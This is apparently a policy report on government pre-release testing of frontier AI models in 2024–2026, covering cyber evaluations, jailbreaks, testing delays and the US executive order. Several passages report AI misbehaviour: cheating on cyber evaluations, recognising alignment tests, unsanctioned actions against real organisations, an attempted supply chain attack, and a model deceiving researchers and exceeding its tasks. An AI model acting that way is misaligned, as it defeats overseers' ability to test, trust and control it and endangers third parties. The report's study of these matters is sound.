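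The improvement was uneven across the industry. In its December 2025 trends report, UK AISI compared two models released six months apart and found that, for some types of harmful request, jailbreaking one took 40 times as much expert effort as jailbreaking the other. But the institute had found weaknesses in every system it had tested.

### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

In April 2026, UK AISI reported on two models with far greater cyber skills than the models of 2024. Anthropic announced the first, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April and limited access to a small group of users. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a success rate of 73% on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. The 2024 tests had consisted mostly of challenges at the two lowest levels.

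By then, UK AISI had also built simulated company networks, because real attacks require many steps in sequence. One simulation has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely, and UK AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. On average it completed 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

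Mythos Preview did not complete a second simulation, of an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary office network that an attacker has to cross first, so the test showed little about how it would handle industrial equipment. Neither simulation had defenders trying to stop the attack, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks once it had access to them. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

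OpenAI published the system card for GPT-5.5 on 23 April. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that UK AISI found the model's cyber skills similar to those of Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 also became the second model to finish one of the simulations. Unlike Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 was available to the general public, so its safeguards mattered more. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the institute cautioned that the model's scores did not necessarily reflect what ordinary users could get from it.

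UK AISI also tested those safeguards. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the institute's experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had given them. OpenAI then made several changes to the safeguards, but UK AISI could not verify that the final safeguards worked because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration fault.

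OpenAI also had evidence from outside testers it had hired. It reports that the final safeguards blocked every serious cyber jailbreak that their campaigns had found and verified. That is reassuring about those attacks, but it does not replace a second attempt by the team that had broken the earlier version in six hours. The government's test had found a serious fault and prompted changes, but OpenAI released the model before the government could confirm that the changes had fixed it.

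### What a short test can and cannot establish

A test is most informative when the model succeeds. A model that takes over a simulated network has the skills to do so, and one working jailbreak proves that a safeguard can fail. Comparing a new model with older ones can also show that it is much more capable, as it did for Mythos Preview.

A failed test is harder to interpret than a passed one, because the model might have succeeded with better instructions, more attempts or more computing power. The institutes expected users of Sonnet and o1 to discover techniques that their own staff had missed, and UK AISI wrote that it could not estimate the upper limit of o1's cyber skills in the time it had. This problem grew with later models. UK AISI capped each attempt by Mythos Preview at 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write, and the model's performance was still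 improving when it reached the cap. According to a summary of later research in UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*, raising such caps changes both the measured capability and the apparent speed of progress.

The model may also change after the test. About a month after its first report on Mythos Preview, UK AISI tested a newer checkpoint, a version saved later in the model's development. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) quotes the results. The newer version finished the company network in six of ten attempts, up from three, and finished the industrial simulation, which no model had done before, in three of ten. The April result for the industrial simulation was therefore out of date by mid-May, although the model's name had not changed.

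Some models behave differently because they recognise a test. Apollo Research, a private testing organisation, examined GPT-5.5 before release and found that in 22% of samples the model's written reasoning showed at least moderate awareness that someone was testing its alignment, up from 17% for an early version of GPT-5.4. Apollo did not find substantially elevated risk of catastrophic harm from scheming, but wrote that this awareness made some of its results harder to interpret. A model that lacks a skill can also score well by finding a shortcut to the answer. In July 2026, UK AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Its scores may therefore be too high for some tasks and too low for others, and evaluators can tell which only by reading the records closely.

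Testing also carries risks. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents took what UK AISI called "sustained, unsanctioned action" directed at real people and organisations. The institute later examined why one model, Mythos 5, had attempted a software supply chain attack. It tightened the security of its tests but wrote on 1 October that work remained. An institute that asks for models with powerful tools and few safeguards must be able to contain them, which takes money and preparation.

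Some behaviour appears only after long use. Anthropic ran a 24-hour review of Mythos Preview's behaviour before letting its own staff use the model more widely as an agent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the most worrying behaviour emerged later, while the company was monitoring that internal use. The paper considers testing before release necessary, but argues that control should rest mainly on gradual release, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. A longer test would catch some of these problems, but others depend on conditions that arise over months of real work, which testers can only partly reproduce.

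## Whether testing before release amounted to a pause

An institute can test a model for a month without delaying its release if the company is still training its filters and preparing the launch during that time. Testing acts as a pause only if the company would otherwise have released the model sooner.

### The counterfactual test

Government testing caused a de facto pause if the company would have released the model earlier without the testing. The length of the pause is the number of days between that earlier date and the actual launch.

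Suppose a company will finish its own preparations on 1 June. If the government's testers finish on 20 May and find nothing to fix, the company launches on 1 June and there is no pause. If they need until 10 June and the company waits, the pause lasts nine days. If the company launches on 1 June anyway, there is no pause, and the testers report on a product that customers already have.

More generally, let R be the day on which the company completes its other preparations, and G the day on which the testers have finished and the company has repaired what they found. A company that waits will launch on the later of the two days, so the pause in days is

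max(0, G − R).

G depends on what the testers find as well as how fast they work. If they finish on 20 May but report a fault that takes three weeks to repair, G is 10 June. The formula assumes that the company would have missed the fault without the test. If its own staff would have found it on 25 May, the repair would have lasted until 15 June, so the government's test would have brought the launch forward by five days.

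A test that fits inside a schedule the company set for other reasons does not delay the release. But testing can delay a model that launches on its planned date, because a company that expects two weeks of government testing may add them to its schedule from the start. Without the test, the model would have come out two weeks sooner.

If a company delays a release for its own reasons, and would have done so without the government, the delay is not a de facto pause, even if a government institute was testing the model at the time and welcomed the delay.

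The same reasoning applies to legal waiting periods. A 30-day waiting period does not delay two merging companies that need 45 days to arrange their financing, but it still gives antitrust officials 30 days to review the merger.

### What the dates show

Public accounts of government tests usually give the model's launch date but rarely the date testers received it. "Missing" in the table means these accounts give no date.

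| Model | Start of government access | Launch | Publication of findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Missing (before launch) | 20 June 2024 | Missing |
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Missing (before launch) | 22 October 2024 | 19 November 2024 |
| o1 | Missing (before launch) | 5 December 2024 | 18 December 2024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Missing (after launch) | 25 March 2025 | Missing |
| ChatGPT Agent | UK AISI: May 2025, for safeguards; CAISI: missing | July 2025 | 12 September 2025, by OpenAI |
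| GPT-5 | UK AISI: May 2025, for safeguards | August 2025 | 12 September 2025, by OpenAI |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Missing (before launch) | 7 April 2026, to selected users | April 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | Missing (before launch) | 23 April 2026 | April 2026 |

The two entries for May 2025 refer to UK AISI's work on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, which began with a prototype, so they do not show when the institute first had the finished models. The dates therefore do not show how long a government had any of the eight finished models before the public did.

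The institutes published their reports on the upgraded Sonnet and o1 after the launches, but according to NIST, they had already given the companies their findings. The publication dates therefore do not show whether either company delayed its launch to wait for those findings.

Other dates give rough limits on how long US AISI had each model before release. It announced its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on 29 August 2024, 54 days before the launch of the upgraded Sonnet and 98 days before that of o1. Unless it received a model before the announcement, it had Sonnet for less than eight weeks and o1 for no more than 14. It may have had either model for only a few days. The limit does not apply to UK AISI, which had been testing Anthropic's models since at least June.

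Anthropic says it first used an early version of Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026, six weeks before it announced the model. If government testers got access no sooner than Anthropic's own staff, they had at most those six weeks to test it before the announcement.

The upgraded Sonnet is a useful case because the findings were bad. Both institutes had got past its safeguards. *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, a later publication by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, described "significant shortcomings." Anthropic still released the model. The dates don't rule out a delay of a few days for discussion or repairs. But the institutes had also said that other companies' models had similar weaknesses, so holding back this one alone would have done little for safety.

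### How much time testers had

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time its own staff and outside groups were given for safety tests from months to days. GPT-4's testers had up to six months, and one person familiar with that work said that some dangerous capabilities had emerged only two months in. *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (Chivers, 2025) covers the reported cut, and Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* gives more detail.

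Testers of OpenAI's forthcoming o3 model might have less than a week to test it. One person who knew about the model's development said the company had tested more thoroughly when the technology was "less important". A current tester, quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, thought OpenAI should have been getting more cautious.

OpenAI replied that it needed less time because it had automated some of its tests, and that it had tested its models and reduced the catastrophic risks. The argument about time has some merit. A computer can ask a model thousands of questions and grade the answers overnight, and testers who already know which dangers to look for can find them faster than the people who first examined GPT-4.

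But automation saves less time on work that needs human judgment. US AISI and UK AISI had to run their full set of tests on o1 twice, and they wrote that they could have reached clearer conclusions with more time and resources. A tester with only a few days may have to skip the second round. Automation also would not help much with finding a capability that people discover only after weeks of trying different approaches.

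The newspaper's sources were anonymous, but OpenAI explained the shorter tests in its reply and, in Windows Central's account, did not dispute them. The report does not cover how much time OpenAI gave governments. In May 2025, a month after the report appeared, UK AISI began working on OpenAI's safeguards and continued through two product launches. OpenAI could therefore give outsiders little time with a finished model and still work with them on safeguards for months.

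People quoted in the press reports said that demand for new products limited the tests, which suggests that testers did not control when OpenAI launched its models. Windows Central also cites a 2024 report that OpenAI sent out invitations to a GPT-4o launch party before the safety team had run its tests.

The GPT-5.5 case is better documented because the evidence comes from OpenAI itself. The company released the model before UK AISI could verify the final safeguards. In the formula's terms, the testers needed longer than the company was willing to wait. OpenAI may have paused earlier for a shorter time, since changing the safeguards after UK AISI broke them may have taken extra days, but its account does not settle whether it did.

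When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it disclosed that UK AISI had made progress toward a universal jailbreak in early testing, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5*.

### Looking for a delay that a government finding caused

The clearest proof of a de facto pause would be a company's statement that it delayed a launch because a government institute had reported a problem. The published accounts of the tests in the table contain no such statement. NIST's summaries of the Sonnet and o1 tests mention no postponed launch. OpenAI and Anthropic described many repairs they made after government tests in 2025, but did not say that any of these repairs delayed a launch.

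There is therefore no documented example of a delay from before June 2026, but delays may still have occurred. Companies rarely publish their internal launch dates, so outsiders cannot see when one slips. Governments also withheld details of the testing. Michelle Donelan would not name the models that UK AISI was testing in April 2024, and NIST did not release its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. If a company included government testing in its original schedule, even its internal files would show no slip.

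Neither the company nor UK AISI had much reason to publicise a delay caused by outside testing. The company would be admitting that outsiders had found a problem its own staff had missed. UK AISI had disclaimed responsibility for release decisions, so it could not easily take credit for a delay.

Even so, the lack of evidence makes it unlikely that government tests caused long delays before June 2026. A company would struggle to conceal for months that it was holding back its best model at a government's request, because employees talk to reporters and customers notice when a rival pulls ahead. The Wall Street Journal learned of OpenAI's decision to hold back a model in September 2026 before the company had announced it. A delay of three or four days would be much easier to miss if nobody outside the company was expecting the launch.

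### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

The most famous restriction on a model in early 2026 could be mistaken for an effect of government testing, because UK AISI had tested Mythos Preview in advance and the general public could not use it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven other organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, as launch partners that would use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain such software.

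According to the model's system card, Anthropic limited the release because the model, in the company's own testing, had found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. The company wanted defenders to be able to use the model first. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks, did not require it to limit the release.

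Anthropic gave the model to outside testers, including government organisations, who looked at risks such as cyber attack, loss of control and weapons of mass destruction. The company used their results in its overall risk assessment, in which it concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. That conclusion gave it little reason to restrict the model. Without the government tests, Anthropic would still have had its own cyber findings and would probably have made the same decision.

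UK AISI's main contribution was to check the company's claims independently, which was valuable because calling a product too dangerous to sell also advertises it. *That Mythos moment*, a commentary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, describes the institute's task as finding out whether the model really was a step change in cyber capabilities.

Cost may have been another reason for the limited release. Before the announcement, the forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted in *AI #162*, pointed to a draft in which Anthropic called the model very expensive to serve, and suggested that the expense was also holding up a release. The prices fit his suggestion. Anthropic charged Mythos Preview users $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, two and a half times what it charged nine weeks later for Claude Fable 5, the first model of that class it offered to the public. The high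 price does not disprove the safety motive, but Anthropic might not have been ready to serve the model to everyone in April even without security concerns.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays the Wall Street Journal's report that the company had meant to launch the model in October. During internal testing, the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and attempted actions beyond its assigned tasks.

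Press accounts differ on whether OpenAI postponed or cancelled the release. The Associated Press's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) treats it as a delay, while Gangwar treats it as a cancellation. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* more cautiously reports that OpenAI had "chosen not to release" the model. Either way, customers would not get it in October.

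The Associated Press attributes the decision to concerns that OpenAI's own researchers voiced. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Neither Jain's statement nor the press accounts mention a government test.

Political pressure may still have mattered. The announcement came one day before AI executives were due to meet President Donald Trump in Washington. A week earlier, OpenAI had paused the training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation. A company in that position has good reason to avoid launching another model that exceeds its instructions. But general pressure is different from a test result or a request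 to wait, and on the available evidence, the company chose to delay.

### Anthropic's delays, November 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced several delays in an essay published on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents the company's measures as first steps toward voluntarily following the rules he would like legislators to adopt. News reports conflated some of these delays, which affected different stages of a model's life cycle.

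The six-week delay that made headlines concerned pretraining, the initial stage of training. According to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights. No safety incident prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) also describes a delay in training, which Anthropic would extend if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

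*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) instead reports a six-week delay to a public release. This seems to be a mistake, and it matters because a government cannot run a pre-deployment test on a model that the company has not begun to train. Starting training later may eventually delay the launch, but a test of the finished model could not have caused this delay.

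Anthropic had separately paused the general release of new frontier models, as *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) also reports. Amodei writes, in a passage Johnson quotes, that the pause delayed some launches and would last until the company had improved its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect harmful requests. The company had found, he writes, that these "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models required. Anthropic had also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

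The pause in general releases comes closest to a waiting period, since it kept models from the public until Anthropic had dealt with a known weakness. Unlike a waiting period, it had no fixed length, and Anthropic could end it whenever it judged the classifiers good enough. Government testers may have influenced that judgment. UK AISI and CAISI had spent part of 2025 breaking Anthropic's classifiers, and UK AISI had made progress against those of Fable 5. But Amodei attributes the decision to Anthropic's own standard and does not mention a government finding. Johnson names three outside evaluators working inside the company, METR, SecureBio and Accenture, all of which are private organisations.

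Such delays set a company back against its competitors, which helps explain why it might be unwilling to wait for a government. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors did not seem alarmed, however. ABC News reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though other news may have contributed. A company that announces its own delay can present it as evidence of high standards and decide when it ends.

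## How the agreements and the institutes changed in 2025 and 2026

Companies still gave the British and American institutes access voluntarily in 2025 and 2026, but the institutes' purposes, partners, freedom to publish and right to see a model first all changed during those years, in some cases more than once.

### New names and narrower purposes

Peter Kyle renamed the British institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, at the Munich Security Conference. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would concentrate on serious risks "with security implications". These included the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber attacks, and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office. The institute would not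 focus on bias or freedom of speech.

This was narrower than the government's aim in 2023, when it launched the institute to "explore all the risks", the technology site eWeek reported. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI's effects on society, said he was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

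Kyle insisted the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. The published tests support them, since neither of the 2024 joint reports measured bias. The new name mostly described the pre-release testing the institute was already doing.

Kyle did add one instruction, telling the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed" (Kyle, 2025, letter to the chair of the Commons science committee). The institute can test an open-weight model without anyone's permission once it is released, but it still needs the developer's help to test a model before release. In *AI Security Institute*, a statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) described the work as "rooted in the strength of our partnerships" with the leading companies, and did not announce any power to test a model if its developer refused.

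On the day of the renaming, the government also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore uses of AI in public services, and said it hoped for similar agreements with other leading companies. The agreement gave Britain a commercial reason to stay on good terms with a company whose models it tested. There is no sign that this made the tests less strict; UK AISI spent part of that year breaking Anthropic's filters.

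The American renaming was more openly political. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), published on 3 June, Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". US AISI had worked through voluntary agreements, so it is unclear which of its standards had limited anyone.

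Lutnick kept the voluntary agreements and the tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. He also told the renamed centre, CAISI, to compare American AI systems with those of adversaries, look for backdoors in the adversaries' systems, and "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". A British law that made American companies wait for a test could well count as burdensome, so the US government's main tester of frontier models could be required to argue against legal waiting periods abroad.

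He did not list any tests that CAISI would stop. His examples of "demonstrable risks" omit a model's ability to improve other AI models, which US AISI had measured in 2024, and the danger that people lose control of an AI system. He introduced the examples with "such as", so the category could include both. Kyle, by contrast, told Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them.

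CAISI continued testing, although Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that observers had expected a pivot from safety to acceleration. In 2025 it worked on OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards and published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Testing these open-weight models requires no access agreement, but it happens too late to influence their release.

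### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes terms much like those of August 2024, with evaluation before and after release and joint research. Like the 2024 announcement, it mentions no minimum testing time and no duty to wait for the results.

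CAISI had also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson told Axios that both partnerships were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (memorandums of understanding). NIST's announcement does not include the old or new terms, so outsiders cannot tell whether the renegotiation gave testers more or less time with a model.

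The clearest addition is support for testing in classified environments. In 2025, Lutnick had put CAISI in charge of unclassified evaluations. On a classified system, a weapons specialist can ask a model about secret methods without revealing the questions to the company's staff, and can check the answers against what the government knows. But the results are much harder to publish.

Under the new agreements, evaluators from across government may take part in the tests, and they regularly give feedback through a group called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the group includes experts from the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health.

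NIST also wrote that developers "frequently" supplied models with safeguards reduced or removed. OpenAI and Anthropic had described doing this in 2025, and NIST's wording suggests that it had become normal practice. But "frequently" does not mean always, and nothing in the announcement suggests that CAISI can require developers to supply such models.

By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased advanced models. At least some companies therefore gave access well before launch, or to models they might never launch. It is unclear how many of the evaluations took place before release, because NIST's description covers evaluations both before and after release and the announcement does not break down the total.

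The day before the announcement, news outlets reported that the White House was considering executive action that might include clearing new models before release. As with the Californian bill of August 2024, companies could cite a voluntary agreement if politicians proposed a compulsory scheme.

Within a week, the Commerce Department removed its page about the agreements. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that by Monday 11 May the link led to an error message, and later to CAISI's home page. The deleted page had described reviews for cyber vulnerabilities, military misuse and other national security flaws, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* later noted that the department gave no explanation. The agreements seem to have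 survived, since Reuters still listed the three companies as participants in late June.

### Meta and the others outside

CAISI's announced agreements cover five of the nine companies that discussed testing at Bletchley Park. The other four are Amazon, Inflection AI, Meta and Mistral AI.

On 23 June 2026, the New York Times reported that the administration had been pressing Meta by email to submit its models for voluntary review. Reuters' *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise* (2026) relays the report, which describes Meta as the only major American developer without an agreement. Meta had launched its Muse Spark model that April. The company told Reuters that it was "working through the details" and hoped "to sign the agreement soon". A Commerce Department spokesman confirmed to Quartz (2026) only that CAISI talks to companies about voluntary agreements.

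Neither Meta nor CAISI appears to have announced a signed agreement since then. In August, the AI Now Institute, a research organisation often critical of the industry, named Meta among the companies taking part in the White House's new review process for frontier models (*The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*). In September, Meta also signed a White House pact on independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*), but signing it does not give CAISI a model to test. Meta may be sharing models with the government through the review process, but its status with CAISI is uncertain.

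### CAISI stops publishing

On 9 June 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the models it reviewed. The article, by Amrith Ramkumar, was headlined "White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow", according to a footnote in a letter by the Republican senator Ted Budd (2026).

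Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises its account. One of the officials who gave the instruction was Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity. The pause was to last while the government carried out a 2 June executive order that set up a voluntary review of frontier models. Officials worried that people could use advanced models such as Mythos for cyber attacks or biological weapons. CAISI would keep testing models and sharing its findings inside the government.

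The White House did not deny the report. A spokeswoman, Liz Huston, told the Journal that the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort, with numerous agencies contributing to its success". People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that some officials believed the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The order assigned classified testing of models' cyber skills to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. A month earlier, NIST had described CAISI as the industry's primary point of contact in the government.

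There is a reasonable case for some secrecy. A report that ranks models by their ability to break into networks could help a criminal choose one, and an adversary can learn from a list of failed tests what the government is looking for. UK AISI withheld its biology results in 2024, presumably for similar reasons. But it published its cyber results, whereas the American instruction, as reported, applied to CAISI's model reviews in general.

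Budd objected on 30 June in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House's science office. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) reproduces the letter. Budd supported the NSA's role but asked the administration to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had warned American businesses about security flaws in Chinese models. His second point is hard to rebut, because anyone, including an attacker, can already download and study DeepSeek's models.

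Five months after the instruction, CAISI was still not publishing. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November, adds that members of Congress began asking for an explanation in August. The White House did not answer the news agency's specific questions about the centre.

The same report describes CAISI as struggling. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In April, its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, lost the job after four days, which Transformer attributes partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director. Two former officials said the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could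 lead officials to soften or suppress findings, while others think it could bring the centre more influence and money.

The administration has also kept the rules of its new review process from the public. It finished them in August but had not released them by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The AI Now Institute wrote that only the participating companies would know the details. Smaller developers were unhappy about this, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). Their reaction is understandable, since a company cannot prepare for a test whose rules it has not seen. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. The administration then declined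 to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

None of this reduced CAISI's access to unreleased models. It may have made companies more willing to cooperate, because a bad result was less likely to become public. OpenAI, at least, had called for a stronger tester a week before the Journal's report. But the agreements carried no penalties, so the prospect of a critical report was one of the few pressures on a company that ignored what the testers found. US AISI publicly reported in November 2024 that it had got past Sonnet's safeguards in every category it tried, but after June 2026 the public would learn of a similar American finding only from the company, a leak or the British institute.

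### The White House asks to go first

UK AISI also nearly lost its early access to new models in September 2026. Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from Cairncross's office. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

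A senior administration official told Politico that the United States wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. When asked why, the official said, "Because they're American companies", and added that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. UK AISI had tested Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 before they launched earlier that year. The official's claim can be true only if American testers had finished with each of those models first, which can't be determined from the public dates.

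The security argument has some force. If a model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, the first government with access can repair its own networks before others can attack them. Giving more organisations access also increases the risk that someone steals the model. But Britain is a close ally, and UK AISI had already handled several such models. It also had a far larger budget than CAISI and had found faults that mattered to American users, including a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. American agencies such as the NSA could make up for some of CAISI's weakness in cyber testing, but a British test would still have added a second group of experienced adversarial testers before launch.

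Testing in sequence also takes longer than testing at the same time. If each government needs two weeks, a company can have all the results in two weeks by giving both access on the same day, but it needs four if the British have to wait for the Americans. A company that has scheduled only two weeks must then delay its launch or let the British test a product that customers are already using. Although the request did not forbid British tests, it made companies more likely to have to choose between speed and thorough testing.

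Anthropic had already launched one model, Claude Mythos 5.1, without first giving it to UK AISI. It wrote in its announcement that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", and said it was working with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners as quickly as possible. That wording suggests Anthropic was following the government's wishes, but its motive is not certain because it declined to comment to Politico. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that his institute lacked access.

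On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the request also applied to these models. Neither company confirmed this to Kelly, and neither responded at first to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). If Kelly is right, British testers lost their chance to influence those launches but could use the models afterwards. They could not use Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic had not released it outside the United States.

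On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed the decision and that American developers could again give UK AISI early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, describes the reversal as part of a softer American line on international safety work. Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment, and the story does not mention whether UK AISI then received Mythos 5.1.

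The episode lasted less than three weeks in public, but it showed that the British tests had little protection. UK AISI had a good reputation and a record of useful findings, and no company had accused it of mishandling a model. It still lost access because a third party had asked the companies to withhold it. The published Bletchley statement did not entitle Britain to access to any particular model. Britain could protest to Washington, but it had no procedure for challenging the request and could not oblige Anthropic to refuse it.

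A British law would have helped only partly. Parliament could ban companies from offering a new model in Britain until UK AISI had tested it, which would give companies that wanted British customers a strong reason to provide access. But Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 to British customers in September, so it could have obeyed such a law without giving British testers access to the model.

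## The voluntary 30-day access period in the US order of June 2026

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, called for a voluntary scheme in which developers could give the federal government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with selected outside organisations. The 2024 and May 2026 announcements of American testing agreements had not given a number of days for a test.

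An executive order instructs federal agencies. It can impose new duties on companies only through powers Congress has already granted, as De Mooy (2026), an AI policy consultant, notes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*.

Much of the order concerns defending computer networks. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the full text in the Federal Register, directs agencies to protect their own systems and to form a clearinghouse where government and industry coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches. It also aims to make security tools, including the most capable AI models where appropriate, easier to obtain for organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Anthropic had given a similar reason two months earlier for limiting access to Mythos Preview, saying it wanted defenders to use the model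 before attackers could.

### The steps in section 3

Section 3, which covers new models, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the scheme in consultation with NIST and White House officials.

The order first required a classified process for benchmarking models' cyber capabilities, and a threshold. A model that passes the threshold is a "covered frontier model". The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside the scheme. CAISI could still test it under its own agreements.

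Other laws and bills have set thresholds by the amount of computing used to train a model. De Mooy cites California's vetoed SB 1047, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and the EU's AI Act, with 10²⁵. A developer can calculate the amount before training starts, but adjustments after training can make a model much more capable while barely changing the total. A capability test can detect such changes, but only once there is a model to test, and if the threshold is secret, the developer may not know how close the model is to it.

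Under the order, the director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. The phrase follows a clause about setting the threshold, so it could mean that the director sets the threshold or decides which models have passed it. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) and the think tank IAPS both describe the director as deciding which models qualify. The order names no other official for either task.

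The order then states that developers "would be able to" ask whether a model under development is covered, give the government access if it is, and work with the government to select trusted partners, the organisations that receive the model before general release.

| Stage | Who acts | Time set by the order |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark and threshold | Three agencies, with the NSA director | Within 60 days of the order |
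| Designation of a model as covered | Developer asks; NSA director decides | None |
| Government access | Developer provides the model | Up to 30 days before planned release to trusted partners |
| Release to trusted partners | Developer, after selecting them with the government | Date planned by the developer |
| General release | Developer | None |

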